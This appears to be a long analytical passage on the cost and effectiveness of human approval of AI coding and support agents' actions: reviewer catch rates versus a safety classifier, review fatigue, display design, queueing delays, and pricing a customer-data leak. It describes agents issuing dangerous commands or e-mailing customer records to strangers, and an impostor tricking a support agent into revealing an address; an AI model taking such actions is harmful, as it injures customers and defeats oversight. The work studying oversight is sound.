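The retailer's assumed catch rate of 0.5 may be far too high for routine prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who took part in a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

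Auto mode, in which a classifier instead of the user judges the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Having a person check whatever the classifier allowed would have added little protection in this experiment. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of them, or about 5%.

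In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when the question seems worth their time. Anthropic also examined real sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, though users had chosen their own mode and a model did the grading.

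The company was testing its own product and announcing that the product would become the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a developer with a live database at stake might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The announcement gives no figure for how often the classifier or the testers blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so the 89% can't be weighed against those mistaken blocks.

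Evidence from real code reviews is consistent with the decline over a session, though less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some of this shift may be justified, if the code improved or the reviewers learned which agents to trust.

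If catch rates fall with each prompt, a needless prompt costs more than the reviewer's time. A drop of 12 percentage points over 50 prompts is 0.24 points per prompt, so each later review of a deletion with an expected loss of $100 prevents about 24 cents less harm. With ten such deletions still to come in the session, one needless prompt costs $2.40 in missed errors, which is more than the labour for the review itself. Simulations of tiring reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also favour sending people fewer actions than the maximum. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of automation also wears away the skills reviewers need, though no one has put a price on this effect.

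### A glance or a careful review

With a catch rate of 0.136, a quick look can cost more than it saves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured slower reviews, in which twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. With the agent's ordinary display, they took almost four minutes per answer and were right 73% of the time. That 73% counts the correct answers they accepted as well as the wrong answers they caught. The paper's figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, a catch rate of 0.54.

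Suppose a glance takes 15 seconds, a careful review takes four minutes, and the reviewer's time costs 75 cents a minute. Each also costs 50 cents for the interruption and the provisional $1 for waiting.

| | Glance | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's time | $0.19 | $3.00 |
| Interruption and waiting | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Cost of one review | $1.69 | $4.50 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 54% |
| Cost per harmful action caught, if 2% are harmful | $621 | $417 |
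| Expected loss above which it beats no review | $12.43 | $8.33 |

On these figures, the retailer should never choose the glance. Running an action without review is cheapest if its expected loss is below $8.33, and the careful review is cheapest above that. After 50 prompts, the catch rate for a glance has fallen to 5%, so each harmful action it catches costs $1,690.

The result depends on the fixed cost of $1.50 per prompt, which applies however briefly the reviewer looks. If interruption and waiting together cost less than about 75 cents, a glance would be the cheapest way to prevent some small harms. The two catch rates also come from different tasks. Participants in the slow study knew their job was to look for mistakes, and half the answers they saw were wrong, so they were probably more alert than an employee who sees one bad request a week.

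A longer review also doesn't guarantee a better one. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, described staying busy with a system without really thinking about what it produced. The retailer therefore can't infer the catch rate from the time its reviewers spend, and has to measure it by planting errors.

### Showing reviewers the consequences

A better prompt might raise the catch rate for less than the price of a four-minute review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions. In one of its examples, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless, but several steps earlier it had copied raw invoice rows into that file. A reviewer can't see the problem from a prompt that describes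 only the final step.

Each volunteer used one of four displays, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
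| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence saved about five seconds compared with the log. It may also have prevented more bad approvals, but the estimated reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

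For the retailer, moving from the short description to the consequence display would add 17 seconds, or 21 cents, to each review and raise the catch rate from 45% to 76%. Based on those numbers alone, the change pays for itself when an action's expected loss is above about 70 cents. But reviewers also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%, and the review formula assumes they never refuse any. If each wrongful refusal costs $5 to sort out, the extra refusals add about 30 cents to a typical review and raise the break-even point to about $1.60. That is still well below the $6 at which the retailer starts reviewing actions, so the consequence display is worth using for every action it reviews.

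The catch rates are unlikely to carry over to other settings. Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The two studies used different commands, and they also differed in how often requests were harmful. In one, every second request was harmful, while the other had a single harmful prompt per session.

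Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less success with a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met or not, and linked it to the evidence. Participants who spotted an error did so in 230 seconds instead of 271, but participants still caught only 13 of 24 errors. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The green ticks may have reassured them, since the display repeated the agent's mistakes about which requirements it had met.

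Information about consequences can also go to a program instead of a person. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and showed a language model what the command had done. On tasks with hidden dangers, this cut harmful outcomes to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, including auto mode.

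## What it costs to make users and agents wait

The $1 the retailer adds to each review for waiting has so far been a guess. A blocking approval, which stops the agent until a person answers, takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, but the customer may wait much longer because other requests came first or the reviewer has gone home.

### How a two-minute review becomes a wait of hours

If 60 requests arrive together and one employee reviews them, the last one waits about two hours. Queues also build up when staff have enough time on average, because requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model in queueing theory, requests reach a single reviewer at random and the time each one takes varies widely around the average. The average wait before a review starts is then

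review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's working time that reviews take up. For a two-minute review, the waits are as follows.

| Share of time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 38 minutes |
| 98% | 1 hour 38 minutes |

If a reviewer is already busy 90% of the time, sending them 9% more requests would make the average wait more than five times as long. Waits would be half as long if every review took exactly two minutes. But a request made at 6 p.m. waits until 9 a.m. even if there is no queue.

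### Four costs of a blocked action

Let t be the length of the wait. Apart from the reviewer's time and the interruption to their work, a blocking approval can impose four costs.

| Cost | Formula |
|---|---|
| The user's waiting | a × v × t |
| Work held up elsewhere | h × (t − s), or nothing if t is less than s |
| Value lost while the action waits | V(0) − V(t) |
| Good actions refused or abandoned | (1 − p) × (r × R + (1 − r) × q × A) |

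For a user, v is the value of an hour of their time, and a is the share of the delay they spend waiting, which is 1 for someone watching a chat window and 0 for someone who has gone to bed.

When a delay holds up other work, h is the hourly cost of the people or equipment that can't proceed, and s is the slack, the time before anyone needs the result. If the retailer sends all its refunds to the bank in one file at noon, a refund requested at 6 p.m. has 18 hours of slack, so leaving it overnight holds up nothing. Wages can be a poor guide to h. British transport appraisal has valued faster freight journeys by the cost of employing a lorry driver, but the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change updates to road freight values of travel time* announces guidance based on new evidence, due to become definitive in May 2026.

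V(t) is the value of the action if it happens after a wait of t. Suppose the agent notices that the shop is selling a $60 item for $20 and asks to correct the price. If two sell every hour, the delay costs $80 an hour. A two-minute wait costs $2.67, and a 15-hour wait costs $1,200.

In the last formula, p is the probability that the action is harmful, r is the share of harmless actions that reviewers refuse, and R is the cost of a wrongful refusal. Customers abandon a share q of the remaining harmless actions during the wait, at a cost of A each. If a wrongful refusal costs $5 and reviewers refuse 8.3% of harmless actions, the rate Hossain and colleagues found with a short description, refusals add an average of 42 cents to each review of a harmless action.

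Refusals can matter much more than this. Including them in the comparison between reviewing an action and running it changes the review threshold to

p* = (c + r × R) ÷ (d × L + r × R)

If wrongly stopping a deletion delays a database migration and costs $100, refusals at the 8.3% rate raise the threshold from 0.12% to 0.45%.

### The price of waiting time

Transport agencies have had to price waiting for decades, because shorter journeys are a large part of the benefit of a new road or railway. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) builds on a 1997 method that values an hour as a percentage of hourly income and gives upper and lower bounds for testing. An older revision from the department valued time on local personal trips at 50% of earnings, time on business trips at 100%, and time spent waiting or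 changing between services at 100% of the wage.

A 2026 table from Caltrans, California's transport department, gives the current federal values of travel time in 2024 dollars. An hour of local personal travel is worth $21.80, and an hour of business or truck travel is worth $37.20. Analysts should double the value for time spent waiting, so an hour of personal waiting is worth $43.60, or 73 cents a minute.

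The doubled value is probably too high for a customer in a live chat. Like someone at a bus stop, the customer can't leave without losing their place, but they may be on a sofa with another window open. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Transportation Cost and Benefit Analysis II* notes that ten minutes in a comfortable seat cost a traveller less than ten minutes standing on a crowded bus. A two-minute wait costs $1.45 with the doubling and 73 cents without it, so the retailer's $1 was a reasonable guess for this case.

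The transport values fit office work less well. An employee whose agent has stopped can usually do something else, so the wait costs little. If they sit and watch, the employer loses the full cost of their time instead of half their wage. At the rates used for reviewers, two minutes of waiting costs $1.20 for a customer-service employee and $4.14 for a security analyst.

Multiplying these hourly values by the full length of a long wait would also overstate its cost, because users don't watch the chat window the whole time. At $43.60 an hour, for example, a 15-hour overnight wait would come to $654.

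### The $1 charge for an order change

Suppose a customer asks the agent at 6 p.m. to change an order. The table compares an immediate two-minute review with a decision at 9 a.m. the next day. The inputs are assumptions, except for the values of time and the refusal rate.

| Cost | Reviewed at once | Left overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's waiting | 2 minutes at 73 cents: $1.45 | 3 minutes to pick up the conversation, at 36 cents: $1.09 |
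| Work held up | $0 | A packing bay at 50 cents an hour, from 7 a.m. to 9 a.m.: $1.00 |
| Value lost | $0 | 20% need express delivery at $8: $1.60 |
| Refused or abandoned | 8.3% refused at $5, then 1% abandoned at $20: $0.60 | 8.3% refused at $5, then 10% abandoned at $20: $2.25 |
| Total | $2.05 | $5.94 |

Without the 42 cents for refusals, the delay costs about $1.60 if someone reviews the change at once and $5.50 if it waits overnight. Including refusals and the $2 for the reviewer, a review costs $4.05 or $7.94. For a mistake that would cost $150, the threshold is then 5.4% for an immediate review and 10.6% for an overnight one, compared with 4% at the original review cost of $3.

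The retailer can still use $1 as an average. If about 60% of the actions under review have a customer waiting and delaying the rest costs nothing, the average charge is 98 cents. The gate would work better with a separate figure for each action, since an overnight wait costs nothing for the refund and $1,200 for the wrongly priced item.

The delay cost also depends on whose losses count. The $1.45 is the customer's loss. If only the retailer's losses count, a prompt review of the order change has a delay cost of 18 cents, from the few customers who give up. If both count, A should cover only the lost sale, or the annoyance of waiting will be counted twice.

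### Waiting for the reviewer to be free

Interrupting a reviewer shortens the customer's wait but disrupts the reviewer's work. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, treat this tradeoff as a choice of how long to hold a message for a busy person. Under bounded deferral, the system holds the message until the person is free, but interrupts if a time limit runs out first.

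The calculation must include the cost of delay, which Horvitz and other colleagues earlier called the expected cost of delayed action (ECDA). It averages the cost over how urgent a message might be. If holding an order change for an hour creates a 10% chance that it misses the last van, and missing the van costs $8, the expected cost of the delay is 80 cents.

Let k be the cost of interrupting a busy reviewer, f(t) the cost of a delay of length t, and g(t) the probability that the reviewer is still busy at that time. The expected cost of setting the limit at t is

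W(t) = (k + f(t)) × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(x) × f(x) dx

The part before the integral covers the case where the reviewer is still busy at the limit, so the retailer bears the cost of the interruption and the whole delay. The integral covers the cases where the reviewer becomes free earlier, at time x, so the only cost is the delay up to x.

The formula becomes simpler if a busy reviewer has the same chance, λ, of becoming free in each minute. Waiting another minute is then worthwhile as long as

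f′(t) < λ × k

The system should wait while a minute of delay costs less than the cost of an interruption multiplied by the chance of avoiding it in that minute. It should never interrupt if delay always costs less than this, and should interrupt at once if delay always costs more. A limit on waiting is useful when the cost of delay is low at first and then rises suddenly.

Suppose the order change needs approval within ten minutes to catch the van. The reviewer is on a call that will last another five minutes on average, with a 13.5% chance of lasting more than ten. Interrupting the call now costs $1.50. Waiting for the call to end, however long it takes, costs an average of $1.08 in missed vans. Waiting until the deadline and interrupting only if the call is still going costs an average of 20 cents.

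Busy people may become free sooner than one would expect. Achloptas and Horvitz recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 users of a telephone system at Microsoft, and the spells averaged 43 seconds. A prompt is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one, so when one arrives at a random moment of a busy spell, about 53 seconds would remain on average. If an interruption costs 50 cents, holding the prompt until the spell ends is worthwhile when delay costs less than 57 cents a minute. But the system judged who was busy from the program in use and whether it detected conversation, so switching to another window could end a busy spell while the person was still mentally occupied.

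A reviewer on a long call is a harder case. With five minutes left on average and an interruption cost of $1.50, the limit is 30 cents a minute. A customer's time is worth more than that with or without the doubling, so holding prompts until the call ends pays only when no customer is waiting for the answer. (The $1.50 is the reviewer's own price, however, and leaves out the caller whom the interruption also keeps waiting.)

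### Checks partway through a long task

An agent doing a task with many steps can ask for approval after every step, at the end, or somewhere in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually read back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

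Their model gives the expected time to finish a task from step i if the next check comes after step j:

T[i, j] = check + P(no error) × best(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × (find + correct + redo + best(m − 1))

Here best(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, and the sum covers each step m at which the first error might have occurred. Checking less often reduces the time spent on checks, but errors take longer to find and leave more work to redo. A program solves the formula by working backwards from the last step.

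The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

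All of these comparisons used runs with a planted error. A run without one would take longer under the schedule, because the user would make extra checks and find nothing. If it took about 12 seconds longer, as runs with late errors did, the schedule would save time overall only when more than a quarter of tasks contain an error. The simulated agents' error rates would spoil about two-thirds of tasks, far more than today's best agents would spoil on chores like these. The model would schedule fewer checks for a more accurate agent.

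It also measures every mistake by the time needed to redo the work. That works for an error in a shopping cart, but not for a deleted database or an e-mail sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other costs and compulsory checks for high-stakes actions.

### Idle agents at Anthropic

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck for agents' output. In Fortune's account of the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

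A person who runs five agents and always attends to one of them leaves each idle 80% of the time without wasting any of their own time, so the 80% figure doesn't mean the company loses 80% of what its agents could produce. A paused agent costs little to keep, and unlike an idle employee, it doesn't stop anyone from starting another. The 80% also includes time spent waiting for the next instruction, not just for approvals.

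In his commentary *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. He also repeats the study's estimate that an engineer would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. If people can't use the output they already have, answering an agent sooner may only add to what goes unused. And when someone's attention is fully taken up, answering one agent sooner delays the answer to another.

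Delay does destroy value when an urgent request has to wait. An engineer in the study compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed about an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. If each request came with an estimate of f(t), the gate could put the most urgent ones first.

### Blocking, batching and the right to cancel

The retailer could save requests for a set time, or let actions go ahead after a delay unless someone cancels them. Either way, it wouldn't have to stop the agent and interrupt a reviewer for every request.

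| | Blocking approval | Batched approval | Delay with a right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | Until a reviewer answers | On average, half the time between batches | Fixed in advance |
| Interruption per request | 50 cents | 5 cents in batches of ten | None if nobody has to respond |
| If nobody answers | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run | The action runs |

Batching saves 45 cents of interruption per request. With a batch every four hours, the average wait is two hours, so batching is cheaper when delay costs less than about 22 cents an hour. It therefore suits refunds that aren't urgent, but not requests that keep a customer waiting in a live chat. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes a developer who handles even blocked requests in a single half-hour each morning. When an app sends more than ten requests in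 a minute, Kin, the approval product the article promotes, puts those after the tenth into one hold that the user settles with one answer. That saves time, but the user may approve 30 actions without looking at any of them.

A right to cancel limits the wait. If the agent corrects the $20 price after 15 minutes unless someone objects, the delay costs $20 instead of the $1,200 it could cost overnight. But the action also goes ahead if nobody has reviewed it. If reviewers look at only 40% of actions before time runs out, a catch rate of 0.5 falls to 0.2. For a deletion with an expected loss of $100, that leaves $80 instead of $50, so deletions should stay blocked until someone answers.

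Customers can also have the right to cancel. An e-mail could tell them that their parcel's delivery address will change in 30 minutes unless they object. They know the correct address better than any reviewer, and reading the message costs a few cents of their time. The expected loss on an order change is $3, which is too small to justify a $3 review. If 30% of customers read the message in time and spot any mistake, it prevents 90 cents of that loss. This doesn't help when an agent e-mails a customer's records to a stranger, because the e-mail has already gone out by the time the customer hears of it.

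## Pricing a data breach or a loss of privacy

The retailer provisionally prices an e-mail that sends 500 customer records to a stranger at $80,000. That is 500 times $160, the average cost per customer record in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. IBM's figure measures what a breach costs the company. The retailer could instead base the price on what a court would award the customers, or on what the customers think their privacy is worth. The price can then range from $1,000 to nearly $500,000, depending on the court and on how the customers are asked.

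### How IBM arrives at its figure

IBM's annual report on data breaches is based on interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. For the 2026 edition, Ponemon studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million, according to IBM (2026). For malicious breaches in which the attackers used AI, IBM's average was $6 million. *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Security Management, gives this as the overall average.

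Ponemon asks people who dealt with a breach what it cost, under four headings. These were the averages in the 2025 report.

| Heading | Average cost | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | $1.47 million | Investigation, audits, crisis management |
| Lost business | $1.38 million | Downtime, lost customers, damaged reputation |
| Response after the breach | $1.20 million | Help desks, credit monitoring, legal costs, discounts, fines |
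| Notification | $0.39 million | Letters and calls to customers, dealing with regulators |

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that detection and lost business made up 63% of the total cost of a data breach in 2026, about the same share as the year before.

All of these are the company's losses. A customer's losses count only if the company pays for them, for instance through free credit monitoring. IBM's total doesn't include the weekend a customer spends changing passwords and closing accounts.

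The estimates are also rough. Interviewees mark each cost on a number line instead of stating an amount, and part of the total is an extrapolated value for lost customers. Ponemon doesn't pick the organisations at random, so IBM warns against attaching margins of error to the results.

Ponemon calculates the cost per record by dividing total losses by the total number of records. For customers' personal data, the result was $179 in 2024 and $160 in 2025. The average breach cost 12% more in 2026, and if the cost per record rose as fast, it is now about $180. The cost in India is much lower. IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) gives an average cost of 255 million rupees and an average size of 39,500 records, which is about 6,500 rupees a record, or $74 at the exchange rate implied by IBM's 2025 figures. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost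 of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average cost of an American breach at $11.5 million, so an American retailer should expect to pay more.

### Why cost per record misleads

Much of the cost of a breach doesn't depend on its size. A lawyer has to read the same statutes whether 500 customers are affected or 50,000. A single average cost per record therefore tends to be too low for small breaches and far too high for large ones. IBM says nobody should use the average to price a breach of millions of records, because the largest breach in its 2025 study had 113,620. The smallest in the 2026 study had 2,590, according to Security Management, so the retailer's leak is smaller than any breach in that study.

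Jay Jacobs, who studies security data, tested the average on 115 American breaches from Ponemon's 2013 and 2014 reports. In Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach*, he found that multiplying records by a fixed price explained 13% of the variation in cost in one year and 2% in the other. (A person's height, he points out, explains about 25% of the variation in weight.) A formula using logarithms explained 51%:

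ln(cost) = 7.68 + 0.76 × ln(records)

Because the exponent is 0.76 rather than 1, doubling the number of records raises the cost by 69% rather than 100%.

Later work on other data found an even weaker link. Verizon (2015), the telecoms company, fitted a similar line to 191 insurance claims, in which doubling the records raised the cost by about 34%. Jorion and Freund (2023), in *The True Cost of a Data Breach*, used 164 breaches since 2019 from a commercial database and got 24%. Their formula is

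ln(cost) = 9.005 + 0.307 × ln(records) + 0.172 × ln(employees) + 0.894 (if there is a lawsuit) − 0.163 (if the records are personal data)

The table applies each method to the retailer's leak and to a leak of 5 million records. For Jorion and Freund's formula, we assume 200 employees and no lawsuit.

| Method | 500 records | 5 million records |
|---|---|---|
| $160 a record | $80,000 | $800 million |
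| Jacobs's formula | $244,000 ($487 a record) | $267 million ($53 a record) |
| Verizon's line | $50,000 ($101 a record) | $2.5 million (50 cents a record) |
| Jorion and Freund's formula | $116,000 ($232 a record) | $2.0 million (39 cents a record) |

At 500 records, the highest estimate is five times the lowest. At 5 million, it is 400 times the lowest, and real cases suggest that both extremes are wrong. Theriot and Gowan (2023), in *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact*, report that after a 2015 breach of 82 million records, the health insurer Anthem spent $281 million on its response, $115 million on a settlement and related costs, and $16 million on a fine, or about $5 a record. At $160 a record, the breach would have cost $13 billion. Verizon's line gives less than $9 million even for a breach of 100 million records, partly because insurance claims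 leave out many of a company's indirect losses.

The retailer's leak is small enough that these extremes don't matter, but the formulas also understate the average harm, which the review threshold depends on. A line fitted to logarithms gives something closer to the median, and a few very expensive breaches pull the average above it. Verizon's range for a single breach of 1,000 records is $3,110 to $1.46 million. If costs follow a log-normal distribution with that much spread, the average is about 3.3 times the median, and Verizon's $50,000 estimate for the retailer's leak becomes about $170,000.

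The data may also exaggerate the cost because the formulas are based on leaks that turned out to be expensive. Only 1.8% of the breaches in Jorion and Freund's database had a recorded cost, and they fitted their formula to those. If the agent e-mails a customer file to the wrong delivery firm and someone there deletes it, the leak will probably never enter such a database.

Estimates of a typical incident have the same weakness. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarises a study by the policy researcher Sasha Romanosky of 12,000 incidents, including breaches, thefts of intellectual property and misuse of personal data. The typical breach cost about $200,000, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue, or $80,000 for a retailer with sales of $20 million. Recorded losses have since grown, and Cyentia Institute's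 *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median loss at almost $3 million. Yet in NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 66 of 8,936 insurance claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion reached $5 million. IBM's average is therefore a poor estimate of what a breach would cost a small shop.

For a leak this small, the retailer can get a better estimate by adding up the costs of responding. Sixty hours each from a lawyer and a security analyst would cost about $16,400 at the hourly rates used earlier for reviewers. Letters, phone calls and credit monitoring might bring the total to $20,000. That total excludes fines, which depend on the kind of breach as well as its size. Theriot and Gowan found that fines and court judgments were less likely after malicious breaches than after errors, and less likely when an outsider caused the breach. An agent's misaddressed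 e-mail is an internal error, so the retailer shouldn't expect a regulator to be lenient just because nobody attacked it.

### What courts and statutes award

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people claim $107 to $799 each, or their actual losses if those are greater, when a company's poor security exposes certain unencrypted data. For 500 customers, that is $53,500 to $399,500. But this applies only to sensitive combinations, such as a name with a Social Security number or an e-mail address with its password. A file of names, postal addresses and orders probably wouldn't qualify, so statutory damages for the retailer's leak may be zero.

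The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation, including for non-financial harm, but leaves the amount to the courts. German courts had to set an amount after data on more than 500 million Facebook users appeared online in April 2021. According to the law firm DLA Piper, unknown people had collected the data through a search function that matched phone numbers to profiles. A court in Bonn awarded one user €250, according to 2B Advice's *Facebook scraping* (2024). The appeal court in Cologne then awarded him nothing, ruling that losing control of data was not enough to count as harm.

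In November 2024, the German Federal Court of Justice disagreed with the Cologne court and sent the case back. It said that around €100 would be acceptable for loss of control alone. Heise online expected this to disappoint the many users who had asked for €1,000 or more. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the court considered a single-digit sum too low, and warns companies not to be misled by how small €100 sounds. Facebook had six million affected users in Germany, so €100 for each would total €600 million.

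At $1.15 to the euro, €100 for each of the retailer's 500 customers is $57,500. The Facebook case is only roughly comparable, because anyone could download the Facebook data, while the retailer's file goes to one stranger but also shows where people live and what they buy. The ruling is useful because the court put an amount on the loss of control itself, without requiring proof that anyone had misused the data.

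What companies actually pay per person varies far more than these awards do. Theriot and Gowan give the totals for the following American cases.

| Organisation | Records | Payment | Per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthem | 82 million | $115 million, settlement and related costs | $1.40 |
| Quest Diagnostics | 34,000 | $195,000, settlement | $5.74 |
| Aetna | 12,000 | $19 million, settlement | $1,583 |
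| University of Rochester Medical Center | 537 | $3 million, regulator's fine | $5,587 |

The last case is almost the same size as the retailer's leak, and the fine alone is more than 37 times the provisional $80,000. But that fine followed the theft of medical records, which American law protects more strictly than a list of orders. This legal difference doesn't explain the gap between Quest and Aetna, since both cases involved health records. Settlements also depend on the strength of the evidence, the cost of going to trial and how many people file claims, so dividing them by the number of victims poorly measures how much each one suffered.

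How to use these amounts depends on whose losses count. If only the retailer's losses count, it should multiply an award by the chance of having to pay it. If one customer in ten claimed €100, the leak would cost the retailer $5,750 in compensation. If everyone's losses count, the €100 serves as an estimate of the harm to each customer, including the nine in ten who never claim. The compensation should then be left out, because the retailer loses what the customer gains, and adding it to the harm would count the same loss twice.

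### What people say their privacy is worth

A customer's own valuation ought to be the best measure of what they lose. Unfortunately, it depends heavily on the question.

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, ran an experiment with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Each woman was offered a gift card for filling in a survey. Purchases made with a $10 card would not be linked to her name, but the researchers could see what she bought with a $12 card under her name. Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other, while others chose between them.

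| Starting point | Share who ended up with the private $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the private $10 card | 52.1% |
| Chose, with the $10 card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose, with the $12 card described first | 26.7% |
| Held the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

Everyone in the table had the same two options. Women who already had privacy were five times as likely to keep it as women without it were to buy it for $2. The difference between the two middle rows is less certain and could be due to chance. Another group chose between an identified $10 card and a private $12 card, and 95.7% took the private one, so the women understood the offer.

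Limited income can't explain this gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, since only $2 was at stake and a given card would leave both groups equally well off. The women seem to have valued privacy more when they thought of it as theirs.

Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found a larger gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give a company access to it. That is 16 times as much, whereas studies of other goods often find that people demand about twice what they would pay. Respondents also demanded more when the survey led them to think of health data instead of demographic data. This matters for a retailer because an order history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy.

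None of these amounts was measured for a leak, so applying them to one takes some guesswork. In the mall, about half of the women with a private card gave up their privacy for $2. If $2 is the median price, 500 records are worth $1,000. The survey's prices are per month, and the retailer can't take back a leaked record, so the total depends on how long the exposure matters. If it matters for a year, the leak comes to $30,000 at the price people would pay for privacy and $480,000 at the price they would accept to give it up.

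The customers' right to privacy is a reason to use the amount they would accept for losing it, but that number is also less reliable. Unlike the women in the mall, the survey respondents didn't have to turn down actual money. Acquisti and colleagues also report a suggestion by the marketing professor Shane Frederick that people name a high price to signal that their dignity isn't for sale. Someone who does this is objecting to the sale, so the retailer would be wrong to treat the answer as a price.

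A more basic difficulty is that most people have never had to find out how bad a loss of privacy is. Acquisti and colleagues call the costs "often amorphous", and ask how bad it is if somebody knows what you bought from Amazon yesterday. Respondents' answers may be the best available guess, but they don't describe a harm that the respondents know well.

### When it matters who receives the data

For most of the 500 customers, one stranger seeing their address changes nothing. But a customer who has fled a violent ex-partner may have to move house, or may be attacked, if the ex-partner gets the address.

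All three kinds of price miss most of this harm. IBM's average includes it only when it costs the company money, and Romanosky notes that a breach may be bad for the victim without changing how the company behaves. The German award covers only the loss of control, not anything worse that follows. Winegar and Sunstein's figures are medians, so they would stay the same even if the few people in the greatest danger demanded far more.

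The missing harm is probably small on average for the misaddressed file. Suppose two of the 500 customers are in hiding, and each would have to spend $30,000 to move if the person they fear learned their address. If the stranger has a one in 10,000 chance of passing each address to that person, the expected harm rises by $6. If the file ended up on a public website and the chance rose to 5%, the increase would be $3,000. Both sums leave out injury and death.

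The danger is much greater if the ex-partner contacts the support agent, pretends to be the customer and asks which address is on the account. That leak exposes only one record. If it is priced at $160, the review threshold is 3.75%, so the agent could answer without review despite a 3% chance that the caller was an impostor. If the true harm is at least the $30,000 it costs to move, the threshold is at most 0.02%.

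The number of records is therefore the wrong basis for pricing this action. The retailer could let customers mark their address as confidential and apply an ask rule to any request to reveal or change it. It could also deny all requests to read an address aloud, since a genuine customer already knows it.

### A low, a middle and a high price

The retailer can price the misaddressed file by adding the harm to customers to its own costs, which are the $20,000 for lawyers, analysts, letters and calls. The low price counts only those costs and assumes that no customer claims compensation. The middle price adds the German court's €100 for each customer, and the high price adds $80 a month for a year. All three prices leave out fines and lost customers.

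| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's own costs | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
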